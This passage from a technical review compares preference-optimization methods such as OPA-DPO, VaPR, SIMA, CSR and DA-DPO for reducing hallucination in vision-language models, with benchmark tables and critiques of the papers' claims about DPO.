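Yang and colleagues retested the released versions of several models. These are results for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

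| Training | Examples | AMBER, descriptions with a hallucination | AMBER, coverage | Object HalBench, captions with a hallucinated object | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.7% | 51.6% | 55.7% | 61% | 83.0 |
| HA-DPO | 6,000 | 35.6% | 52.1% | 54.0% | 65% | 81.4 |
| POVID | 17,000 | 34.3% | 51.3% | 50.7% | 60% | 84.3 |
| RLAIF-V | 16,000 | 16.2% | 50.4% | 16.0% | 38% | 83.5 |
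| OPA-DPO | 4,800 | 11.6% | 47.9% | 13.0% | 45% | 83.2 |

According to the abstract, OPA-DPO reduces the hallucination rate by an additional 13.26% on AMBER and 5.39% on Object HalBench compared with RLAIF-V. Those figures are percentages of the untrained model's rate. OPA-DPO's rates are 4.6 and 3.0 percentage points lower than RLAIF-V's.

The AMBER lead is unlikely to be chance, since the test uses 1,004 descriptions. The Object HalBench lead is nine captions out of 300, and it depends on the retest of RLAIF-V, because RLAIF-V's own paper reports 8.5% for its 7B model. RLAIF-V remained ahead on MMHal-Bench.

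OPA-DPO's descriptions also cover fewer of the real objects. In one example, the image shows a young man sitting on steps and looking at his phone. The trained model describes his sweatshirt, his backpack and the graffiti on the step, but leaves out the phone. The score on LLaVA-Bench did not fall, so this caution had little effect on general helpfulness.

The AMBER lead depends on the extra losses as well as the corrections. When Yang and colleagues removed the image-side loss and the anchor, the 7B model's rate rose to 16.2%, the same as RLAIF-V's, though that run is hard to interpret because about 15% of its descriptions got stuck repeating themselves. Raising the image-side loss to five times the chosen weight lowered the rate below the published result, to 9.3%, but coverage dropped to 43.5% and a fifth of the descriptions repeated themselves.

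The method also worked on a newer model. *OPA-DPO*, a Microsoft Research blog post about the work, reports that training on 2,400 examples cut LLaVA-OneVision's hallucination rate by 43.2%.

### How much the fine-tuning does by itself

The fine-tuning step trains the VLM directly on better answers, so it could reduce hallucination even if it did nothing for DPO. Yang and colleagues report results for each step alone and for both together.

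| Training on 4,800 examples | 7B, AMBER | 7B, Object HalBench | 13B, AMBER | 13B, Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 55.7% | 31.8% | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2% | 28.0% | 21.4% | 31.3% |
| DPO only | 22.6% | 23.0% | 27.5% | 32.7% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6% | 13.0% | 12.8% | 16.3% |

The full method's rates are roughly half those of DPO alone, and Yang and colleagues take this as proof that the corrections have to be on-policy. For the 7B model on AMBER, though, DPO did no more after fine-tuning than it did without it. Fine-tuning alone removed 11.5 points, DPO alone removed 12.1, and together they removed 23.1.

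As a share of the starting rate, DPO's effect does look stronger after fine-tuning in three of the four columns. The clearest case is the 13B model on AMBER, where DPO cut the rate by 40% after fine-tuning and 14% without it. The exception is the 7B model on Object HalBench, where the cuts were 54% after fine-tuning and 59% without it. These results give some support to the idea that fine-tuning prepares the model for DPO, but much of the benefit comes from fine-tuning itself. DPO alone cut the 7B model's rates by 35% and 59%, which would be surprising if learning from these pairs were nearly impossible.

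The two steps differ more clearly in their effect on coverage. Fine-tuning on the 4,800 corrected answers raised the 7B model's coverage from 51.6% to 52.8% while reducing its hallucinations. DPO then lowered coverage to 47.9%, so the model's more cautious style came from DPO rather than from imitating better answers.

To check the mechanism directly, Yang and colleagues also measured the average log-probability per token of 200 heavily revised answers. DPO alone hardly changed it, while the full method raised it a lot. This is good evidence that DPO alone did not teach the model to write the corrections, but it doesn't fit their explanation that the first updates raise a correction's log-ratio so far that the pair's weight collapses. If the corrections' probabilities barely moved, DPO's gains probably came from changes in the probabilities of the rejected answers or of related wordings.

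A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning made larger updates than DPO. Its peak learning rate was 20 times DPO's. The original and fine-tuned 7B models had an average KL divergence of 0.276, a measure of how much their next-word probabilities differed. DPO after fine-tuning added only 0.025, and DPO alone moved the original model by 0.039. A DPO run with a higher learning rate and no fine-tuning would show whether the original model could learn the corrections through DPO alone, but the published ablations vary only the parts and weights of the loss, the masks and the amount of data.

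The runs without fine-tuning also skip a step that Rafailov and colleagues had already recommended for preference data from another source. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025), which covers text models, repeats the advice.

### More examples helped DPO more than fine-tuning

Yang and colleagues report that 600 examples were enough for OPA-DPO to beat most of the other methods on hallucination. More data hardly improved the fine-tuned model, but it did improve the model after DPO.

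| Examples | 7B with fine-tuning, AMBER | 7B with fine-tuning, Object HalBench | 7B without, AMBER | 7B without, Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 15.1% | 18.7% | 26.8% | 34.7% |
| 4,800 | 11.6% | 13.0% | 22.6% | 23.0% |

With the fine-tuning step, 2,400 examples did better than 4,800 without it. The rates were still falling at 4,800, so there is no evidence here that 4,800 examples are enough. Doubling the data also doubled the number of DPO updates, from about 300 to about 600, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. More SFT of the same kind is probably not a good substitute for DPO, since extra data improved the fine-tuned model so little.

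### Swapping only the chosen answer

A December 2025 experiment gives a cleaner test because it keeps the same model and changes only the chosen answers. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* first trains LLaVA-1.5-7B on pairs in which the chosen answer is a reference answer. In a second round, the model writes five answers to each question, and the paper's hallucination classifier picks one without hallucinations as the chosen answer and one with hallucinations as the rejected answer. The comparison replaces the model's own chosen answer with the reference answer and keeps the rejected answers and the loss the same.

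| Training | Object HalBench, captions with a hallucinated object | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round | 48.7% | 2.53 | 50% |
| Second round, model's own answers chosen | 13.7% | 2.86 | 34% |
| Second round, reference answers chosen | 24.3% | 2.40 | 48% |
| Second round, own answers, no filter | 19.0% | 2.14 | 65% |

The model's own clean answers worked much better than reference answers. This is the best evidence for on-policy chosen answers in VLMs, but it doesn't show that they work better because the model gives them a higher probability. Two answers from the same model are also similar in length and style, which makes the rejected answer a harder negative and could explain the result.

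Reference answers still halved the hallucination rate on Object HalBench in the second round, so the off-policy pairs taught the model a lot about captions. They barely helped with the open questions of MMHal-Bench. The paper tries to prove that the most likely hallucinated word remains more likely than the correct ones after off-policy training. But the proof covers only correct words other than the one in the training example, so it doesn't rule out that the trained word becomes more likely than the hallucinated one.

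The last row shows the effect of removing the filter, which drops questions where all five answers are clean or all are hallucinated. Keeping those questions almost doubled the data but made every result worse, because some "clean" answers then contained hallucinations and some rejected answers did not. Self-written answers need this kind of check more than reference answers do. The check also required labels. DeepSeek-V3 annotated 8,400 answers to train the classifier, which was also given the correct answer.

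### P²-DPO: the model's own answers from a better and a worse view

In *P²-DPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) don't use a judge. They assume that better visual perception improves a VLM's answers, and build two kinds of pairs from RLHF-V's images and questions, without using the human corrections.

For a focus pair, the VLM's attention map shows which region of the image it relies on. The chosen answer comes from the image plus an enlarged crop of that region, and the rejected answer from the image with that region partly erased. For a robustness pair, the chosen answer comes from the clean image and the rejected answer from a noisy version. The decoding method for the chosen answer favours words that are more likely given the clean image than the noisy one. Of 5,733 pairs, 5,446 remained after those with clumsy wording or an extreme gap in probability were removed.

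The assumption mostly holds. Qwen3-Max, a proprietary text model, compared the pairs with RLHF-V's human answers and flagged 510 pairs, about 9%, because the chosen answer was poor or worse than the rejected one. The filter removed 236 of these, so roughly 5% of the training set still had a doubtful label.

| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | AMBER, descriptions with a hallucination | MMHal-Bench score | POPE F1 |
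|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 1.97 | 85.1 |
| DPO on RLHF-V's human pairs | 34.5% | 2.08 | 86.4 |
| V-DPO on RLHF-V's human pairs | 27.3% | 2.16 | 87.3 |
| Robustness pairs only | 34.7% | 2.30 | 85.8 |
| Focus pairs only | 33.6% | 2.26 | 85.3 |
| Full P²-DPO | 26.7% | 2.43 | 87.4 |

P²-DPO clearly beat ordinary DPO trained on the human pairs, but it also changed the loss. It adds a term that rewards the model for relying on the cropped region, and uses CLIP to balance the two kinds of pairs. With only one kind of pair, the self-written answers did no better than the human ones on AMBER and slightly worse on POPE, though they did better on MMHal-Bench. V-DPO, which gives the image more weight in the loss, came within a point of P²-DPO on AMBER using the human pairs. A gap of a point or less means little, because the full P²-DPO method's AMBER rate is 29.3% in the ablation, not 26.7%.

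On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, P²-DPO lowered the AMBER rate from 29.0% to 24.9%, whereas DPO on the human pairs left it at 29.3%. On the 3B version, P²-DPO lowered the rate only from 39.1% to 38.2%. Training on its own answers can therefore help a stronger model at least as much as a weaker one, though the gain can be small.

Zhang and colleagues explain the advantage with a version of OPA-DPO's argument that doesn't hold. They write that a pair's weight approaches zero as the reference model's probability of the chosen answer does. But the model starts out identical to its reference, so every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, however improbable its answers.

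They also measure how strongly the untrained model favours the chosen answer. The average is −58.5 for RLHF-V's pairs and positive for both kinds of self-written pairs (12.4 and 45.6). Values this large are probably sums over whole answers, and a longer answer almost always has a lower total. The measure is negative for 68.3% of RLHF-V's pairs, and Li, Wen and colleagues found that the chosen answer is longer in 67.8% of them. Much of the supposed distance between RLHF-V's answers and the model could therefore be a difference in length.

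### When another model's answers work better

Experiments on text-only models mostly favour on-policy pairs too. *3D-Properties* (2024) tried all four combinations of on-policy and off-policy answers and got the best results when both answers in a pair came from the model being trained. In *CroCo* (2026), pairs written by aya-3B raised EuroLLM-9B's scores by at most 1.7 points, much less than EuroLLM-9B's own pairs did. The paper attributes this difference to the source of the answers rather than their quality, but the smaller model may also have written worse answers.

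*InCo-DPO* (2025) found an exception. Mistral-Base, which had little training beyond its initial fine-tuning, learned more from Qwen2.5's answers than from its own. A reward model scored Qwen2.5's answers considerably higher, so their quality probably outweighed their unfamiliarity. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had been trained further, learned more from their own answers. If VLMs behave the same way, corrections from a stronger model are most useful early on, when the model's own best answers are still poor.

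## Rejected answers edited to differ only in the error: VaPR at 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 pairs

Two answers sampled from the same model usually match in length and style, which may partly explain why on-policy pairs work well. Editing a correct answer can produce the same match without sampling. In *VaPR* (2025), Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues had a language model take a correct answer and change the fact the question asks about. They trained six VLMs on 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 of the resulting pairs, which is one of the few direct tests of how much preference data a VLM needs.

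### Changing one fact

The chosen answers come from LLaVA-1.5's SFT data. Wadhawan and colleagues dropped unsuitable questions, such as multiple-choice questions and those about text in images. They sorted the remaining 270,000 or so questions by keyword into ten tasks, including colour, counting, spatial relations and captioning, and sampled from each. GPT-4o then received each sampled question, its correct answer and editing instructions for its task, but not the image.

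One question asks how many planes are visible. The chosen answer is "There are four planes visible in the image", and the rejected answer is the same sentence with "six" in place of "four". The paper contrasts this with two rejected answers that are worse for training. One gives the number as seven and adds that each plane leaves a white trail, so a model could learn to avoid longer answers. The other gives the number as five and uses "can be seen" instead of "visible", so a model could learn to prefer one phrasing over the other.

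For colours and numbers, the pipeline temporarily bans replacements that GPT-4o has used too often, because a model might otherwise learn to avoid those few words. In captions, GPT-4o changes half to three quarters of the details it finds, so each edited caption contains several errors. All 30,000 edits cost about $300, or one cent per pair.

Three annotators checked each of 500 pairs against its image. Some of the annotators were also authors of the paper. They agreed closely (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement), and 97% of the pairs met the criteria for a hard negative. But they judged only whether the rejected answer differed in content from the chosen one, not whether the chosen answer was right. The difference can be slight. In one published pair, the chosen answer describes people holding umbrellas in pouring rain, and the rejected answer changes the rain to a light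 drizzle.

Some edits are easy to spot without the image, such as one that gives an adult bear six cubs instead of two. Other edits make the rejected answer more plausible than the chosen one unless the model uses the image. One of these moves a toilet from the middle of the woods into a tiled bathroom. Li, Wen and colleagues found that reward models without images could pick the chosen answer in almost all of POVID's pairs. Wadhawan and colleagues did not report that test for VaPR's pairs, so it's unclear how often a model needs the image to learn which answer is preferred.

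### How closely the answers match

Wadhawan and colleagues compared their pairs with four earlier sets. They measured the Levenshtein distance, the fewest words one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one answer into the other. A long answer has more than 100 tokens.

| | VaPR | HA-DPO | POVID | RLAIF-V | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance, all answers | 6 | 49 | 30 | 62 | 97 |
| Edit distance, short answers | 3 | 24 | 16 | 17 | – |
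| Edit distance, long answers | 19 | 65 | 53 | 76 | 97 |
| Average length gap in tokens | 3 | 18 | 16 | 15 | 27 |

The first row exaggerates VaPR's advantage because edit distance grows with length, and CSR has only long answers. For long answers alone, VaPR's distance is still only about a third of POVID's. In VaPR, length is a weak clue to which answer was chosen. The chosen answer is longer in 21% of pairs, by 10 tokens on average. In the other 79%, the rejected answer is longer by only about one token on average, so these pairs probably include ties.

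### Gains that imitation can't explain

After DPO on all 30,000 pairs, the average relative gain across ten benchmarks was 6.5% for LLaVA-1.5, 4.0% for Qwen2-VL and 1.5% for Qwen2.5-VL. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average gain was about 7%, or 2.3 points. More than half of the relative gain came from LLaVA-Bench and ConTextual (a test of reasoning about text in images), both graded by GPT-4.

The table shows results for the three 7B models on five of the ten benchmarks, with SFT on the same chosen answers as a control. CV-Bench tests counting, spatial relations and distance.

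| Model and training | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | CV-Bench | NaturalBench | POPE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 64.8 | 30.9 | 62.1 | 12.7 | 85.9 |
| with SFT | 64.0 | 30.0 | 59.5 | 12.2 | 83.1 |
| with DPO | 76.2 | 32.9 | 62.9 | 14.5 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5 | 62.1 | 75.7 | 30.8 | 87.3 |
| with SFT | 79.6 | 52.6 | 67.4 | 23.7 | 86.2 |
| with DPO | 96.2 | 65.4 | 76.3 | 32.5 | 87.3 |
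| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 101.4 | 71.0 | 80.1 | 32.0 | 86.3 |
| with SFT | 80.2 | 59.0 | 69.4 | 23.8 | 82.8 |
| with DPO | 101.5 | 72.4 | 81.1 | 32.8 | 86.9 |

SFT made all six models worse on average, so DPO's gains can't come from imitating the chosen answers. This result is clearer than Silkie's, where imitation beat DPO on three of six tests. The VaPR paper lists no separate settings for SFT. Other settings might have done less damage, but they seem unlikely to have produced DPO's gains.

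The Qwen models got much worse when they were trained to copy LLaVA's older answers, but improved when they were trained to prefer those answers to edited versions. The two answers in each pair are nearly the same, so DPO puts little pressure on the model to adopt their style. LLaVA-1.5 had already trained on the chosen answers, but they were probably off-policy for Qwen, which still benefited. Off-policy chosen answers therefore seem to do less harm when the rejected answers share their style.

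These results provide little evidence about hallucination, though. POPE is the only one of the seven benchmarks mentioned at the start that targets it here, and LLaVA-1.5-7B's POPE score fell slightly. Wadhawan and colleagues didn't use CHAIR, AMBER or any other test of invented objects in captions.

Wadhawan and colleagues also report that VaPR reduced the models' tendency to answer "yes". Because NaturalBench's paired photographs have opposite answers, an unbiased model should answer "yes" half of the time. The trained models answered "no" more often than "yes", most clearly in the case of LLaVA-1.5-13B. The researchers attribute the change to better perception. The higher scores partly support that explanation, but the models are now biased towards "no".

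### SIMA and CSR: both answers from the model

SIMA and CSR both get the chosen and rejected answers from the VLM itself. *Enhancing Visual-Language Modality Alignment in Large Vision Language Models via Self-Improvement* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SIMA. LLaVA-1.5 answers each of 17,000 questions from its SFT data twice, once with greedy decoding (always taking the most probable next token) and once with random sampling. The same model is then given the reference answer and picks the better of the two. SIMA therefore still uses existing labels, although Wang, Chen and colleagues describe it as needing no external models or data.

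In the SIMA paper's tests, SIMA lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR$_S$ from 50.8 to 40.9. Using the reference answer as the chosen one and the model's answer as the rejected one lowered it only to 47.3. That agrees with the later experiment in which swapping in reference answers weakened DPO.

SIMA also tested the effect of label accuracy. Its judge is prompted to compare objects, relations and attributes, and removing those criteria lowered its agreement with the researchers from 90% to 78% on 500 pairs. For captions, training on these less accurate labels, which were wrong about a fifth of the time, still gave nearly all the benefit, with a CHAIR$_S$ of 41.5 compared with 40.9 with the full prompt. The MMHal-Bench score suffered more, falling from 2.30 to 2.12, compared with 2.04 before training.

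CSR, from Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, builds answers sentence by sentence. Each candidate sentence $s$ gets a score

$$R(s)=\lambda R_I(s)+(1-\lambda)R_T(s)$$

where $R_T(s)$ is the probability that the VLM assigns to the sentence and $R_I(s)$ is CLIP's similarity between the sentence and the image. With $\lambda=0.9$, CLIP has most of the influence. CSR continues from the highest- and lowest-scoring sentences, and the complete answers with the highest and lowest totals become the chosen and rejected answers. After DPO, the model answers the same 13,000 or so questions again for the next round.

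Three rounds of CSR lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR$_S$ from 48.8 to 21.0, with 80% of the drop coming in the first round. Captions became only about 6% shorter, which explains little of the drop. Most of the improvement didn't depend on CLIP, because CHAIR$_S$ still fell to 24.0 when the VLM judged its own answers without it. But self-judging alone lowered the LLaVA-Bench score from 63.4 to 61.2, whereas CSR raised it to 71.1.

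Zhou, Fan and colleagues also argue against edited answers. They had GPT-4 turn 500 of LLaVA's chosen answers into wrong ones, and LLaVA gave these a lower probability than its own rejected answers. They infer that edited answers are easier for the model to tell apart from the chosen ones and therefore less useful. But they didn't train a model on the edited pairs, and a low starting probability doesn't by itself reduce a pair's weight in DPO. The better objection is that the model may never make the errors the editor invents.

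### Pairs that are too easy

Wadhawan and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL on 10,000 VaPR pairs, POVID's 17,000 pairs, and pairs they made by applying SIMA's method to the same 10,000 VaPR questions. Every run had the same length and settings. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average of the ten benchmark scores rose from 43.8 to 44.0 with SIMA's method, 44.2 with POVID and 45.5 with VaPR. For Qwen2-VL-7B, it rose from 62.9 to 63.7 with VaPR but fell slightly with SIMA's method and POVID. The differences are small, but VaPR also scored highest on the other two models.

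Reward accuracy quickly reached 1 during training on POVID, but rose more gradually on VaPR and stayed below 1. Wadhawan and colleagues suspect that the model separated POVID's answers by length and style instead of content. This is plausible because reward models succeeded on POVID without its images.

Fast learning on POVID doesn't prove that the model relies on differences in length and style. POVID's rejected answers differ from the chosen ones in about five times as many words as VaPR's do, so the model has more chances to tell them apart, including by real errors. Testing the model on new pairs with matched length and style would help to show whether it had learned to recognise those errors.

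Either way, if the margins keep growing, the model stops learning from such easy pairs early in training, and thousands more with the same giveaway would add very little.

### Pairs that are almost the same

SIMA's method had the opposite problem in this comparison. About 20% of the pairs consisted of the same answer twice, many others were nearly identical, and reward accuracy was only about 50%. Wadhawan and colleagues explain this by rewriting the DPO loss as

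$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\text{ref}}]\big),\qquad \Delta=\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)$$

Here $\Delta_\theta$ is the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities under the model in training, and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is the same gap under the reference model. For SIMA's pairs, $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ was about 0 on average. VaPR concludes that the loss then depends only on $\Delta_\theta$, so the reference model no longer restrains training and the model makes overconfident updates from noise.

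The gradient doesn't support this. The DPO loss compares how far the probabilities of the two answers have shifted relative to the reference model, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The loss measures this shift from the starting gap, which is a constant. Suppose $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is 0 for one pair and 20 for another, and training widens both gaps by 5. With $\beta=0.1$, both pairs have a margin of 0.5, so they have the same loss and weight, and the reference model restrains them equally.

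An average gap near 0 doesn't show that the answers are alike, either. A greedy answer is usually more probable than a sampled one, so the gap is usually positive when the judge chooses the greedy answer and negative when it chooses the sampled one. If it chooses each about half the time, large gaps can cancel out.

Pairs whose two answers are identical waste training but don't add noise, because their gradient in Rafailov and colleagues' formula is zero. Their margin also stays at zero, so they never count as correct in reward accuracy. If they make up a fifth of the pairs, an overall accuracy of 50% means the model got 62.5% of the others right, which is still low but better than guessing.

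Arbitrary labels explain the weak results better than the loss of the reference model's influence does. Two samples from the same model may differ only in saying "large" or "big", so the judge's choice between them is arbitrary, and DPO then reinforces it. VaPR's pairs also differ by only a few words, but those words usually make one answer wrong, so near-identical answers can't be the whole problem.

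The high number of duplicates may also come from VaPR's questions rather than from SIMA. Most of VaPR's answers are short, and a model asked how many planes are in a picture will often give the same sentence twice. Wang, Chen and colleagues used questions that call for long descriptions or complex reasoning, where exact repeats should be rarer. They also found that sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the two answers differ more, improved the results.

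### What three sizes can show

The following figures are average relative gains over the untrained model, calculated from the scores Wadhawan and colleagues published for each of the ten benchmarks.

| Model | 3,000 pairs | 10,000 pairs | 30,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 3.0% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.8% | 4.6% | 6.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 1.7% | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 1.0% | 1.7% | 2.9% |
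| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | −0.2% | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.9% |

Wadhawan and colleagues write that LLaVA gains substantially from 3,000 pairs, with diminishing returns after that, while the Qwen models need more data. LLaVA-1.5-7B gained by far the most per pair from the first 3,000, but they produced less than half of its final gain and less than a third of the 13B model's. Both LLaVA models had about three quarters of their final gain at 10,000 pairs. Qwen2.5-VL gained nothing on average from 3,000 pairs.

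Going from 10,000 to 30,000 pairs helped the LLaVA models less than going from 3,000 to 10,000, although both steps roughly triple the data. For the Qwen models, the step to 30,000 helped more. Their gains showed no sign of levelling off by 30,000 pairs, but three dataset sizes are too few to show where they would stop. Many of the differences are only a few tenths of a percent, and each model has one reported run at each size.

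The models also trained for longer on the larger sets. Every run made five passes in batches of 32, which gives about 470 updates for 3,000 pairs and 4,700 for 30,000. The learning rate was the same for all three sizes, so the small Qwen runs may have ended before the models had changed much. Training on 3,000 pairs for 50 passes would match the number of updates in the largest run and show whether the additional pairs matter. It might also lead to overfitting, which would make the need for new pairs clearer.

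Wadhawan and colleagues attribute the Qwen models' slower gains to their stronger earlier training. Stronger models may also make fewer of the simple errors that GPT-4o inserts. If so, 30,000 pairs that target the model's own mistakes could help more than the same number of generic edits.

### An open editor reaches "99%"

To see whether the method needs GPT-4o, Wadhawan and colleagues repeated the edits with Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Qwen's edits were slightly larger, with an edit distance of 10 instead of 6 and a length gap of 6 tokens instead of 3. Models trained on Qwen's pairs reached 99% of the performance of models trained on GPT-4o's 10,000 pairs.

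That figure makes the open editor look better than it is, because the models scored almost as high before DPO. LLaVA-1.5-7B's average over the ten scores was already 96% of what it reached after training on GPT-4o's edits. The average rose from 43.8 to 45.5 with GPT-4o's edits and to 45.0 with Qwen3's, so Qwen3's edits produced about 70% of the gain. For Qwen2-VL-2B, they produced 84%. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, neither set changed the average by more than 0.2 points.

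The sets weren't the same size either. Qwen3 didn't always carry a change through the rest of an answer. For example, GPT-4o turned a bathroom with a large bathtub into a kitchen with a large oven, while Qwen3 sometimes missed the second detail. This happened mostly in captions and reasoning questions, so Wadhawan and colleagues left out 1,000 pairs of each kind and trained on 8,000. The missing pairs could explain some of the gap. An open editor therefore looks good enough for short factual answers, but this test doesn't cover long ones.

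### Where the correct answers come from

Replacing GPT-4o removes the proprietary editor but not the need for correct answers, and some of the answers in LLaVA's SFT data are wrong.

Some errors in the reference answer do little harm in edited pairs. If a caption invents a bench and the editor changes only the colour of a scooter, the bench appears in both answers, so DPO gets little signal about it. If the rejected answer left the bench out, DPO might reward the invention. An error in the edited fact itself is more harmful, and an editor that can't see the image can't detect it. If the reference answer has four planes but the picture shows five, changing "four" to "six" teaches the model to prefer one wrong number to another, and changing it to "five" teaches the model to prefer the wrong number to the right one.

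For fields with few reliable reference answers, Wadhawan and colleagues suggest taking the chosen answers from CSR or RLAIF-V and editing them to create the rejected ones. They haven't tested this. It would make the chosen answers on-policy and keep the rejected ones similar to them, but a judge would again have to check the chosen answers against the image.

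## Getting more from the same pairs: difficulty, selection and text preferences

Most of the methods so far improve a VLM by making better pairs. It can take less work to keep existing pairs and change how much each one counts in training, or to drop some of them. The methods in this section mostly weight or select pairs by difficulty, which usually means how hard it is to tell the chosen answer from the rejected one.

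### How DA-DPO weights a pair

*DA-DPO* (Qiu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) uses BPO's 180,000 pairs, whose rejected answers come from weakened images and inserted errors. It scores every pair with two existing models. CLIP, a contrastive model, measures how well each answer matches the image, and LLaVA-1.5-7B, a generative model, gives each answer's log-probability. A pair counts as easy when the chosen answer scores far above the rejected one.

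The two models are good at different things. CLIP scores the chosen answer higher in 89% of BPO's caption pairs but only 59% of its ordinary questions. For LLaVA, the figures are 51% and 85%. DA-DPO turns each gap into a number between 0 and 1 according to its place in a normal distribution, then averages the two numbers, with more weight for the model that is more accurate overall. If $\hat c$ and $\hat g$ are the two numbers, $a_C$ and $a_G$ the accuracies of CLIP and LLaVA, and $m$ the ordinary DPO margin, the loss is

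$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(\kappa m),\qquad \kappa=1+\frac{a_C\,\hat c+a_G\,\hat g}{a_C+a_G}$$

The factor $\kappa$ lies between 1 and 2 and is larger for easy pairs. This gives easy pairs more weight at first, although Qiu and colleagues describe it as giving them less. A pair's weight in the gradient is now $\kappa\,\sigma(-\kappa m)$. For an easy pair, with both gaps one standard deviation above average, $\kappa$ is 1.84 and the starting weight is 0.92. For a hard pair, with both gaps one standard deviation below average, $\kappa$ is 1.16 and the starting weight is 0.58. Once the margin $m$ reaches 2, the easy pair's weight has fallen to 0.05 and the hard pair's only to 0.10. The model therefore learns easy pairs quickly and then learns little more from them. MM-RLHF also raises $\beta$ for pairs with a large difference, but its stated aim is to give clear pairs more influence.

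### Do easy pairs dominate training?

Qiu and colleagues showed the problem with plain DPO by holding out a tenth of the pairs, sorting them into four groups by difficulty and tracking each group's margins during training. The easiest group's margins grew much faster than the hardest group's. Every pair starts with the same weight, but easy pairs probably share simple clues, so their updates reinforce each other, while updates from subtler pairs point in different directions.

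Qiu and colleagues call this overfitting, but they measured it on held-out pairs, so the model had learned something that also worked on new examples. It may not have learned anything very useful, for instance if the rejected answers have a recognisable style. DA-DPO narrowed the gap between the groups, but its loss is designed to stop pushing on easy pairs sooner, so the narrower gap isn't independent evidence of better learning.

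The benchmark results are more informative. SEED-Bench, in the last column, is a set of multiple-choice questions about images.

| Model and training | AMBER, descriptions with a hallucination | AMBER, coverage | Object HalBench, captions with a hallucinated object | LLaVA-Bench | GQA | SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36.4% | 51.0% | 54.7% | 63.8 | 62.0 | 66.1 |
| with plain DPO | 35.7% | 58.4% | 43.3% | 70.5 | 45.3 | 57.8 |
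| with DA-DPO | 28.0% | 57.4% | 39.7% | 75.4 | 59.8 | 64.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 33.9% | 52.4% | 56.3% | 71.2 | 63.0 | 67.5 |
| with plain DPO | 45.7% | 61.9% | 39.0% | 74.1 | 60.9 | 53.5 |
| with DA-DPO | 32.2% | 59.0% | 37.0% | 74.5 | 61.5 | 61.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 70.4% | 74.8% | 41.3% | 80.0 | 59.6 | 75.8 |
| with plain DPO | 59.0% | 66.5% | 34.3% | 72.9 | 55.0 | 73.7 |
| with DA-DPO | 51.8% | 64.1% | 28.0% | 73.7 | 59.2 | 75.6 |

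With DA-DPO, all three models hallucinated less on both tests than with plain DPO and lost less general ability. They still scored lower on GQA and SEED-Bench than before this training, and LLaVA-OneVision lost 6 points on LLaVA-Bench. On MME perception, LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 1510.7 to 1406.6, about the same as with plain DPO. The two LLaVA-1.5 models hallucinated less while describing more of each image. LLaVA-OneVision described less, which may account for part of its improvement.

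A smaller run on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with 50,000 of the pairs, had more obvious drawbacks. The AMBER rate fell from 48.8% to 42.3%, but coverage dropped by 10 points and POPE F1 fell from 88.6 to 80.6.

### How much of the gain comes from a larger β

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the plain DPO results come from weights that BPO's developers released, which were trained with $\beta=0.1$. DA-DPO multiplies $\beta=0.2$ by $\kappa$, so its effective $\beta$ averages about 0.3.

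When Qiu and colleagues ran plain DPO with $\beta$ = 0.3, its AMBER rate fell to 29.4%, close to DA-DPO's 28.0%, and its GQA score rose from 45.3 to 56.8. Most of DA-DPO's advantage on these two tests therefore comes from a better $\beta$, which is easy to change. But DA-DPO kept its advantage on Object HalBench, with rates of 38.6% to 41.6% across the four values of $\beta$ they tried, compared with 43.3% to 45.3% for plain DPO. It was also ahead on SEED-Bench at all four values, though those scores vary a lot. Weighting by difficulty seems to help, but less than the main comparison suggests.

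DA-DPO also outperformed plain DPO on datasets other than BPO. With 10,000 human rankings from LLaVA-RLHF, plain DPO raised the hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 54.7% to 58.3%, while DA-DPO lowered it to 48.0%. With a sample of 10,000 from VLFeedback, the two methods were almost equal on that test (49.0% for plain DPO and 48.3% for DA-DPO), though DA-DPO did better on AMBER.

Scoring all of BPO's pairs takes about 0.7 hours on one A100 GPU with CLIP and 40 hours with LLaVA. Using CLIP alone lowered the AMBER rate to 31.9% and achieved about half of DA-DPO's improvement over the released model, so a developer with little computing time could skip LLaVA.

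### A quarter of the pairs can match the full set

If easy pairs teach little, one option is to discard them. Qiu and colleagues dropped the easiest 10%, 25% or 50% of the pairs and trained with plain DPO on the rest. The Object HalBench rates were 39.0%, 38.3% and 42.7% respectively, compared with 43.3% for the full set, so half of BPO was enough to match the full set on that test. GQA also improved, but SEED-Bench fell from 57.7 to between 50 and 52, so selection did not preserve general ability as well as weighting did.

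They also trained LLaVA-1.5-7B separately on each quarter of the difficulty ranking, once with CLIP's ranking and once with LLaVA's. Each quarter of BPO has at most 45,000 pairs.

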